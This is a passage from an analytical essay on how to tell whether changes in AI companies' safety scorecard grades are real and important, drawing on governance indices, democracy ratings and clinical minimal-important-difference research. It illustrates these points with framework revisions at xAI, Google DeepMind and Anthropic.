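| Existential Safety | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.08 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.28 | 1.39 | +0.11 |

Both new indicators are in Current Harms, where the average score rose, so they are unlikely to explain the overall fall. A panel that had become stricter in every domain would not explain it well either, because scores rose in half of the domains. But reviewers grade only the domains in their expertise, so the departures from the panel could have affected some domains more than others. Risk Assessment, which fell the most, is also the domain most affected by the new survey questions about outside evaluators' ties to the companies. The p-value for its fall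 is about 0.02, above the 0.008 threshold that corrects for testing six domains.

Scores for Safety Frameworks rose even though reviewers complained that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause development. Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B−, although between the two grades, in February 2026, it released the version of its policy that reviewers criticised for this retreat. A policy can become more detailed while its central pledge gets weaker, and a single grade combines the two. The retreat on pausing is real evidence about the industry, but it doesn't seem to be what lowered the overall average.

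### When scorecards disagree

If several scorecards showed the same movement, a shift in one panel's standards would be a less likely explanation. But scorecards can disagree without any of them being wrong. Investors have long faced this problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies and divided their disagreement into three parts. Differences in how the agencies assessed the same subject contributed 56%, differences in which subjects they covered contributed 38%, and differences in the weight they gave each subject contributed 6%.

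"Measurement" in this breakdown covers more than measurement error. One agency might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits, and they might disagree in the same way every year. The study also found that an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on specific subjects. A reviewer who admires an AI company might similarly grade it generously in every domain.

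All three causes could affect how scorecards compare Meta with Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores them only one point apart, which is well within its estimated error, so its scores don't establish which company ranks higher. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, a gap that an error the size of SaferAI's could hardly explain. The AI Safety Index had Google DeepMind ahead by 0.98 points in December and 0.69 in July.

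Differences in scope explain much more. The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index most closely matches SaferAI's subject, and in July Google DeepMind led Meta there by only one letter step, C to C−. In the other five domains, its lead averaged about a full grade point. But in December, Google DeepMind led by a full point in Safety Frameworks too, C+ to D+. The index's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators but reached a different judgement, so differences in measurement or weights must also have contributed. Both companies have since updated their frameworks, which may be why the grades converged.

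SaferAI's ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta depends on how it weights its four dimensions. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind higher on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%, and Meta higher on the other three. If risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the others, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

The correlations between scorecards are too imprecise to show how closely the scorecards agree. SaferAI's scores and the December AI Safety Index have a correlation of 0.83 across the five companies they share (95% interval −0.19 to 0.99). The Transparency Index's 2025 scores and the December index have a correlation of 0.75 across seven companies (interval 0.00 to 0.96). These correlations also compare only the companies' levels, and scorecards that agree on which companies are best could still differ on whether the industry is improving.

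Scorecards that cover different subjects can show different trends without any measurement error. A company that wrote firmer commitments while publishing less research could score higher with SaferAI and lower on AI Lab Watch. Averaging the two scores would hide both changes.

### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators handle change

Publishers of country ratings have spent decades on these problems. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 economies and six aspects of governance, such as the rule of law and control of corruption. They combine 35 sources, including expert assessments and surveys of households and firms. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the original method, which treats each source as an imperfect signal of the same underlying quality:

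source's score = a + b × (governance + error)

The constants a and b put the sources on a common scale, and sources with less error get more weight. The published standard error for a country is 1 ÷ √(1 + the sum of 1/v over its sources), where v is the variance of a source's error. It is measured in standard deviations of governance across countries. Three sources with a v of 1 would give a standard error of 0.50, and nine such sources would give 0.32.

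Kaufmann and Kraay treat a country's change as statistically significant if the 90% intervals for the two years don't overlap. Very few changes meet this standard:

| Time between scores | Share of changes that are significant |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 27 years | 13% |

With 68% intervals, the share over 27 years rises to a third. The 90% rule is stricter than it sounds, because it would require a change of 2.33 standard errors of the difference if the errors in the two years were independent and of equal size. Under those conditions, about 2% of unchanged countries would exceed the threshold by chance, but the one-year figure is only a tenth of that. This is probably because successive years use many of the same sources and some values carry over unchanged, so much of the error is the same in both years and cancels in the difference. The published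 margins are therefore too wide for judging changes from one year to the next, just as the AI Safety Index's thresholds would be too high if returning reviewers repeated their errors.

Errors that several sources share are harder to deal with. The method gives more weight to sources that agree, but Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge that the data can't show whether sources agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. As an indirect check, they compared ratings from commercial risk-rating firms with surveys of business managers, who are less likely to share the firms' mistakes. For five of the six aspects of governance, the firms agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the surveys. The indicators also exclude expert assessments that are explicitly based on other existing sources. By that standard, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI should not count as two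 independent sources on companies' frameworks.

For most of their history, the Worldwide Governance Indicators could not show a worldwide trend because their method set the global average to zero every year. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision that lets the average move and recalculates every year since 1996. The revision holds each source's scale constant over time, so if all the sources became stricter together, the indicators would show worse governance even if governance had not changed.

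Under the revised method, the global average for regulatory quality has risen significantly since 1996. Yet between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of countries' scores on the six aspects rose significantly, and about 6% fell significantly. An average can show a change too small to detect in most individual countries, provided the sources' standards have not shifted.

Jiang and colleagues calculate the margin of error for a global average by repeatedly leaving out a random tenth of countries. If we similarly leave out one of the eight companies in the AI Safety Index at a time, the fall in the average score ranges from 0.11 to 0.22. Such ranges show how much the average depends on particular cases, but they can't be used to tell whether scores fell because the whole panel became stricter.

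Index publishers can report uncertainty without an elaborate model. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* for the 2025 Corruption Perceptions Index describes a simple average of at least three sources per country, with a standard error based on how much those sources differ.

### The dispute over democratic decline

Political scientists have argued about whether experts' changing standards could create a false worldwide trend. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has country experts rate specific matters such as press censorship and election violence. Its ratings show a global decline in democracy over the past decade. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suggest that some of this decline may come from changes in the experts' standards.

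Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgement, and mostly didn't find it. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen. Leaders have not become more likely to evade term limits. Governments have jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists have been killed. Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Heavy news coverage of democratic decline may have made experts more pessimistic, or leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that these facts don't capture. They think pessimism probably explains at least part of the gap.

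V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some differences between experts by estimating how reliable each expert is and where they draw the line between one category and the next. If one expert habitually calls elections "mostly fair" when colleagues call the same elections "fair", the model can allow for that. Little and Meng object that the model assumes each expert's standards stay constant over time. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, a group that includes leading V-Dem researchers, concede that the model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time.

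They argue that V-Dem's experts have not become more pessimistic in general, and offer several indirect tests. General pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. It should also make countries' scores move together more than they used to, and they don't. Experts who had become stricter should have lowered some of their old ratings, which V-Dem allows, but fewer than 1.4% changed any earlier rating, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

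The first two tests work best when a bias affects every country equally. News coverage concentrates on certain countries, so the pessimism it causes might be concentrated there too. The evidence from revisions doesn't have this weakness, but experts may leave old ratings alone because revising them takes effort.

Knutsen and colleagues also argue that the supposedly objective facts depend on judgment, for example about which candidate represents the ruling party. In one database of elections that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, but on only 58% for one indicator. Many of the indicators concern whether elections are competitive, while the declines in V-Dem's data are most common in areas such as censorship and the repression of civil society. The two sides are partly measuring different things, much like SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

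*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested the pessimism theory more directly in an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their country's trend 0.04 lower than the others did, with a 95% interval from 0.11 lower to 0.02 higher. Answering the global question first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about the quality of restaurants in their country, by 0.08.

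The result counts against a large, immediate effect of global pessimism on judgements about particular countries. But changing the order of two questions influences people much less than years of alarming news, and the interval still allows an effect of a tenth of the scale. Little and Meng identified a possible source of error but did not show that it produced the decline. V-Dem's researchers have good evidence against a uniform worldwide shift, the simplest version of the theory, and weaker evidence against a gradual or selective shift.

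### What works with about ten companies

A full version of V-Dem's model would need far more data than an AI scorecard has. V-Dem has about 4,200 country experts and ratings that go back more than a century. If all seven reviewers of the AI Safety Index graded every company in every domain, they would produce 378 grades. That is enough for a simpler correction that estimates only each reviewer's average strictness compared with colleagues who graded the same companies. If individual grades typically vary by 0.7 points and a reviewer grades nine companies in three domains, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13 points. The institute could then adjust for reviewers joining or leaving, though not for the whole panel becoming stricter.

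The institute would learn very little from V-Dem's test for a uniform shift. The eight companies' scores changed by quite different amounts, but at a reliability of 0.93, random error would produce that much variation even if the panel had lowered every score equally.

Two of V-Dem's practices would still work with few companies. Since 2020, it has asked new experts to rate selected earlier years as well as recent ones, so that they judge the present against a longer history. The institute could ask each new reviewer to grade the previous edition's evidence, which would also show how their standards compare with the earlier panel's. It could also let returning reviewers revise their old grades and publish how many they raised and lowered. If most revisions were downwards, a fall in the industry's average would be weaker evidence of real decline.

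The choice of weights matters as much for ten companies as for 200 countries. Knutsen and colleagues note that the recent decline in democracy is much larger when V-Dem weights countries by population. Weighting AI companies could instead make their decline smaller. The three leaders' scores fell by 0.04 on average and the other five companies' by 0.24. If the leaders counted for 80% of the total, for example because they had 80% of the users, the average fall would be 0.08 instead of 0.16. An average weighted by users is closer to what the typical user experiences than a simple average, which describes the typical company.

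The institute could also track facts that need little judgement, as Little and Meng did. In both editions, the same five companies had published safety frameworks. Anthropic promised in December to publish its whistleblowing policy and had done so by July. These facts don't suggest a general decline, but they are crude, because a company that removes its pledge to pause from its framework still has a published framework.

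## How large a change must be to matter

Dropping a pledge to pause development may matter more than dropping several smaller commitments. The smallest detectable change cannot reflect this, because it depends only on measurement error. Clinical researchers use the minimal important difference to judge whether a change is large enough to matter.

### Asking patients whether they feel better

*Measurement of health status* (Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt, 1989) gives a frequently cited definition of the minimal important difference. This is the smallest difference in score that patients would perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, if the side effects and cost were acceptable.

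Jaeschke and his colleagues asked patients with chronic heart and lung disease to rate their breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function on seven-point scales, and to give a global rating of how much they had changed. They compared the two sets of answers across three studies and found that the minimal important difference was about 0.5 points per question, or 2.5 points on a five-question scale.

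*Assessing health status over time* made such a comparison for three chronic lung disease questionnaires. Patients rated their change on a 15-point scale from −7 to +7. The study counted ratings from −1 to +1 as no change, 2 or 3 in either direction as minimal change, 4 or 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as large. It then averaged the changes in questionnaire score among patients who had answered +2 or +3.

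Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal important change (MIC)*, object that this average is not a minimum. If patients who feel slightly better have gained between 0.3 and 0.9 points, their average gain may be 0.6, twice the smallest gain any of them noticed. Another method uses the cut-off that best separates patients who say they have improved from those who don't. The results in the table are invented.

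| Cut-off | Improved patients below it | Other patients at or above it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 8% | 50% |

The cut-off of 0.5 has the lowest sum, so it becomes the minimal important difference. The result is biased unless about half of the patients improved. Terwee and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on logistic regression, which researchers can correct for this bias.

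In all these methods, patients say how much they have changed, and researchers assume that a slight change is important. This weakness matters for company scores too. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) point out in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* that little research has examined whether such changes are important. Researchers usually don't test the second half of the 1989 definition, whether the change would justify different treatment.

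Researchers also lack a standard vocabulary for these thresholds. Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, found 39 terms for them in 318 articles. Terwee and colleagues use "minimal important change" for one patient over time and "difference" for comparisons between patients, but many researchers use the two interchangeably.

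### Rules based on the spread of scores

An outside judgement such as the patients' global rating is called an anchor. Finding one takes work, so some researchers calculate the threshold from the scores alone. Two common choices are half a standard deviation and one standard error of measurement.

Some evidence supports these rules. De Vet and colleagues describe a review by Geoffrey Norman and others of 38 studies, in which most minimal important differences were close to half a standard deviation. Norman attributed this to people's ability to distinguish about one part in seven, which is close to half a standard deviation. De Vet and colleagues reply that being able to notice a difference doesn't show that people care about it.

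Using half the standard deviation as the threshold for an important change can mislead, because the threshold depends on which companies are graded. In the AI Safety Index, half the standard deviation of the July 2026 scores is 0.42 grade points for all nine companies but 0.16 for the three leaders alone. The same fall of 0.3 at Google DeepMind would therefore count as important if the Future of Life Institute graded only the leaders, but not if it graded all nine companies.

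The standard error rule counts a change of one standard error as important, so the threshold falls as reviewers agree more closely. With December's standard deviation of 0.68, the threshold is 0.22 points at a reliability of 0.90 and 0.07 at 0.99. Closer agreement would therefore make smaller changes count as important, even though the practices behind them would matter no more than before.

Thresholds based on anchors also vary. De Vet and colleagues compare two groups of studies that Kathleen Wyrwich had analysed. The threshold was close to one standard error when the anchor required only a slight improvement, and 2.3 or 2.6 standard errors when patients had to feel a good deal better, although the studies also differed in disease and method. The threshold can also depend on the direction of change. Cancer patients who reported getting worse had considerably larger changes in score than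 those who reported a comparable improvement. These disagreements are at least about what patients value, which the spread of scores doesn't measure.

### Important changes and detectable changes

Suppose a change of 8 points matters on two scorecards. The smallest detectable change is 3 points on one and 15 points on the other, which is noisier.

| | Score changes by 5 points | Score changes by 10 points |
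|---|---|---|
| Precise scorecard | Detectable, but too small to matter | Detectable and important |
| Noisy scorecard | Neither detectable nor important | Important if real, but could be error |

Each combination could occur at an AI company:

- **Detectable but unimportant:** A company gains 6 points on the Transparency Index, just over the threshold for coder error, by confirming facts that affect nobody's decisions.
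- **Detectable and important:** A company ends all outside testing and withdraws its framework, and its AI Safety Index score falls by a full grade point.
- **Neither:** A company rewords a paragraph without altering what it promises, and its score slips by 0.02.
- **Important but undetectable:** A company drops its promise to stop training when safeguards are inadequate, and loses 0.04.

A useful scorecard needs a smallest detectable change below its minimal important difference. This is hard to achieve for individual cases, because the smallest detectable change is 2.77 standard errors, while the minimal important difference is only one standard error by some anchors.

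Passing a test for change doesn't show that the change is large enough to matter. Schünemann, Akl and Guyatt (2006), in *Interpreting the results of patient reported outcome measures in clinical trials*, describe a trial in which respiratory rehabilitation improved breathlessness by 0.6 points more than ordinary care, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 1.03. The treatment almost certainly helped, but the average benefit could have been smaller than the 0.5 points that patients consider important.

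### Who could stand in for the patient

An AI company's safety and governance scores have no equivalent of a patient who can say whether a change matters. The company would be a poor substitute because it benefits from reporting improvement. Almost everyone bears the risks, but people cannot feel a small change in the chance of a catastrophe the way a patient feels a change in breathlessness.

Medicine sometimes lets informed proxies judge whether a change matters to a patient. Schünemann and colleagues accept proxies only when patients can't make decisions about their treatment or prefer to leave them to someone else. According to *Unravelling the mystery of the 'minimum important difference' using practical outcome measures*, a proxy may also be unable to rate something only the patient can feel. Proxies have an easier task with a company's framework, because experts can read the same text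 as everyone else.

The neglected half of the 1989 definition also applies well to companies. A change at a company matters if it would lead an informed reader to act differently. For example, a regulator might request documents, or a customer might commission its own tests. Thresholds would vary among readers, as they do among patients, so an index would have to state whose threshold it used.

### Experts comparing two versions

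Researchers could give experts two versions of a framework with the company's name, the dates and the scores removed. The experts would say which version protects better, how large the difference is, and whether it would change their advice to a regulator. Researchers could then compare the answers with the change in SaferAI's score.

This resembles a method that Terwee and colleagues describe, in which patients read about imaginary people's health and say whether moving from one person's state to another's would be an important change. Clinical researchers have also used expert panels. *Minimal important differences for fatigue patient reported outcome measures* lists a heart disease study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel judged scenarios of how patients had changed, and the study arrived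 at a threshold of 3 points on a fatigue scale from 4 to 28.

Terwee and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients for an anchor study, far more than the number of real framework revisions. *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* had lung patients compare themselves with one another instead of with their memory of their own past health, and comparing frameworks with one another would likewise provide more comparisons. Twelve frameworks would make 66 pairs, but each framework would appear in 11 of them, and the two frameworks in a pair would differ in many ways at once. It would work better if researchers weakened between one and five commitments in a real framework and had SaferAI's coders score the result.

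The choice of experts may largely decide the outcome. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral, which came last in the July index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. Experts who agree with the outlook behind an index will tend to find its score changes important, and there is no equivalent of patients, whose answers can substantially correct experts' judgments in medicine. According to *Interstitial lung disease fatigue and breathlessness (ILD-FAB) programme*, patients typically set smaller thresholds than experts do.

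Separate panels of safety researchers, regulators, business customers and company staff would at least show how much the threshold depends on who sets it. Those running the panels should also report how strongly the panels' judgements correlate with the score changes. Even clinical studies often omit this. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs)*, a review of skin disease measures, found no reported correlation for 17 of 29 thresholds.

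### Legal requirements

With the law as an anchor, a change could count as important if it moved a company into or out of compliance, since a regulator might then act. Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that refer to company frameworks. Companies can demonstrate compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

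But when a law holds companies to their own promises, weaker promises can carry less legal risk. If a company replaces "we will notify the authorities" with "we may notify the authorities", its framework becomes harder to break. Judging changes by legal compliance would therefore mean counting this revision as harmless or even as an improvement. It is also still unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

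Minimum criteria such as those in the EU code don't have this problem, but they show a change only when it crosses the minimum. A company well above the minimum could abandon several good practices and remain compliant. An index must also avoid using the same fact in both the score and the anchor. Signing the EU code is already an indicator in the AI Safety Index, so a company would both raise its score and satisfy the anchor by signing.

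### Later incidents

A decline in score would clearly matter if it predicted harm. Researchers could check whether serious incidents became more common after a company's score declined.

Using serious incidents to determine how large a decline in score matters would take far too long. Suppose an important decline doubles the chance of a serious incident in the next six months, from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 cases with a decline and 200 without. A scorecard that rates nine companies twice a year provides 18 cases a year, so the study would last about 22 years even if half of all cases were declines. The catastrophes that safety frameworks should prevent are rarer still, and researchers should not wait for several to happen in order to calibrate a scorecard.

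Incident counts also depend on how many people use a company's products and how openly it reports problems, so a company that improved its monitoring could appear to become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute already scores companies on major incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI under Current Harms over reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. Researchers would have to leave such evidence out of the score before testing whether the score predicts incidents. Near misses and failed safety tests are more common than disasters and could serve as a partial check, but only at companies that disclose them consistently.

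### Named commitments

The simplest anchor is a list, written in advance, of commitments whose loss counts as important. It might include pausing when safeguards are inadequate, allowing outside testing before release, notifying authorities of serious dangers and protecting whistleblowers. Anyone could check a new policy against the list within a day, and the result would depend little on how many reviewers there were or who they were.

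A list of commitments whose loss counts as a decline does not itself justify the choice of items. A company that replaced a listed commitment with a better safeguard would count as having declined, while the loss of an unlisted one would not count at all. Choosing the items would therefore require some other basis for judging what matters. Expert comparisons could provide one by testing which single deletions lead most readers to change their advice. The list would then summarise judgements that others could repeat, and the publisher could revise it as evidence accumulated.

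### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

Real revisions show how these anchors might work. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft framework with the August 2025 version. The draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version says only that xAI may give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, whereas the later version says "we may notify" and changes "would" to "may" elsewhere too.

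These edits lowered xAI's scores on five of SaferAI's 65 criteria: outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of evaluations, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing. xAI's total fell from 18% in the July 2025 release to 16% in the later paper. If all criteria had equal weight and no others changed, these five scores would have fallen by about 26 points on average, roughly the step from "moderately addressed" to "partially addressed".

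xAI's two-point fall is below the 3.4-point threshold estimated earlier for two complete scorings. If SaferAI re-scored only five criteria, the threshold would be about 1 point, and the fall would exceed it. But Anthropic and Meta also each lost a point between the same two sets of scores, though Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks in that period. The changed wording of xAI's framework is much better evidence that its commitments had weakened than the fall in its total score.

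Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20%, although version 3.0 of its framework weakened several commitments:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
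| Oversight | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors |

Stelling and colleagues report lower scores on four criteria as a result, but do not say how large the drops were. If each score had dropped by 25 points and all criteria had equal weight, the total would have fallen by about 1.5 points. Gains on other criteria may have offset some of this. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas they suggest.

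Low scores also limited how far the total could fall. Every company in the paper scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. If Google DeepMind's earlier score was similar, the new provision on competitors could have lowered its total by at most about 0.4 points through that criterion, however much the provision mattered.

Experts might reasonably disagree about that provision. Stelling and colleagues report a concern that judging a company's risk against its competitors' could lower standards across the industry, because each company that relaxes its safeguards shifts the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Replacing a numerical example with "historical rates" is harder to defend, because it makes it more difficult to tell whether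 a model has reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic released version 3 of its responsible scaling policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains as a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Yet in the next AI Safety Index, Anthropic's composite score fell by only 0.01, and its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B−.

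The averages make this possible. Reviewers don't grade indicators separately, but invented grades for the domain's four indicators show how a serious loss could disappear:

| Indicator | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Risk treatment | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Risk governance | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | 2.3 (C+) | 2.75 (B−) |

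In this example, losing the pledge lowers one indicator by a full grade point, but gains on the other three more than make up for it. With even weights, the one-point loss lowers the composite by only 0.04 points. Gains of a little over one grade point each for watermarking and user privacy would cancel it.

Averaging treats all safeguards as substitutes for one another. This is reasonable for some safeguards, since more outside testing might make up for less thorough internal testing. It is less reasonable for a commitment to stop, which is supposed to apply when the other safeguards fail. An index could cap a company's domain grade when the company withdraws such a commitment, though the publisher would have to justify which commitments trigger the cap.

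A composite therefore has no single minimal important difference. A loss of 0.04 might matter a great deal if it came from a withdrawn pledge but very little if from a benchmark. SaferAI's totals have the same problem. Naver scores 10% overall and OpenAI 33%, but both score 90% on having a board committee that oversees risk. Adjusting the weights would help only if people could agree on how much of one safeguard they would trade for another.

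There is a good case that Anthropic's revision was an improvement overall. The institute reports that reviewers judged the framework the most detailed of any company's and credited its definitions, risk tiers, threat modelling and outside reviews of risk reports. A pause by one company might also achieve little if competitors continued. Some researchers argue that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. A company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic also explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

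The earlier pledge was also weaker than it sounds. Version 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The opposing case is that thresholds, audits and threat models are useful mainly because they can stop a dangerous model. If the company can proceed anyway, it knows more about the danger but has less obligation to act on it. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Conditional pledges can also leave every company waiting for the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these statements all depend on several companies in several countries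 stopping together, and none of the companies has committed to moving first.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused alone. If it would have, the revision removed a real constraint, and better documentation does little to make up for it. Otherwise, the revision replaced a promise the company was unlikely to keep with procedures that outsiders can examine. The higher grade doesn't settle this, because it covers the whole domain. Experts could compare the two policies twice, once in full and once with the pause provisions removed from both. If they preferred the new policy only when those provisions were removed, that would suggest the lost pledge outweighed the other improvements.

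### Recording changes one commitment at a time

Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish change logs with their reasons for each revision. Index publishers could keep such records themselves, and would not need the companies' cooperation. A few entries might look like this:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Clear public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | May notify | No |
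| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | None | No |
| Google DeepMind | Update safety cases | May update them if necessary | No |
| Anthropic | Pause unilaterally | Consider pausing, depending on competitors | Yes |

Listing changes by criterion keeps a gain on one criterion from hiding a loss on another, and a stricter panel cannot create a loss. Individual changes are also easier to detect than changes in a total. If each of SaferAI's criterion scores has an error of 10 points, a score has to move by about 28 points to exceed plausible error. A fall from 75% to 25% on one criterion is well above that threshold, but it lowers the total by only 0.8 points if all criteria have equal weight. Coders who re-scored all 65 criteria from scratch would still produce about three false alarms per company, so every entry in the list should quote the words that changed.

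SaferAI's published quotations would make the first records fairly easy to compile. Going back to the earliest versions of the frameworks would be worthwhile, because comparing only the two latest could miss the loss of a commitment. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk, but no company in the SaferAI paper scores above 10% for such a commitment.

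Recording changes in a policy's wording still requires judgement, because most edits to a long policy are trivial and coders may disagree about whether a rewritten passage is stronger or weaker. Two coders could classify each change separately and publish how often they agreed. A panel that didn't know which company was involved could then rate how much the change mattered. A policy's wording can't establish what the company does, so each entry should also include any evidence about practice.

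Counting the entries would be a mistake, because a company that has made no commitments cannot withdraw any. Anthropic would have at least one serious loss, while DeepSeek, which has no framework, would have none. Publishers could avoid favoring companies that make no commitments by printing each company's changes beside its current score, which would show DeepSeek's lack of commitments as clearly as Anthropic's withdrawal of one.
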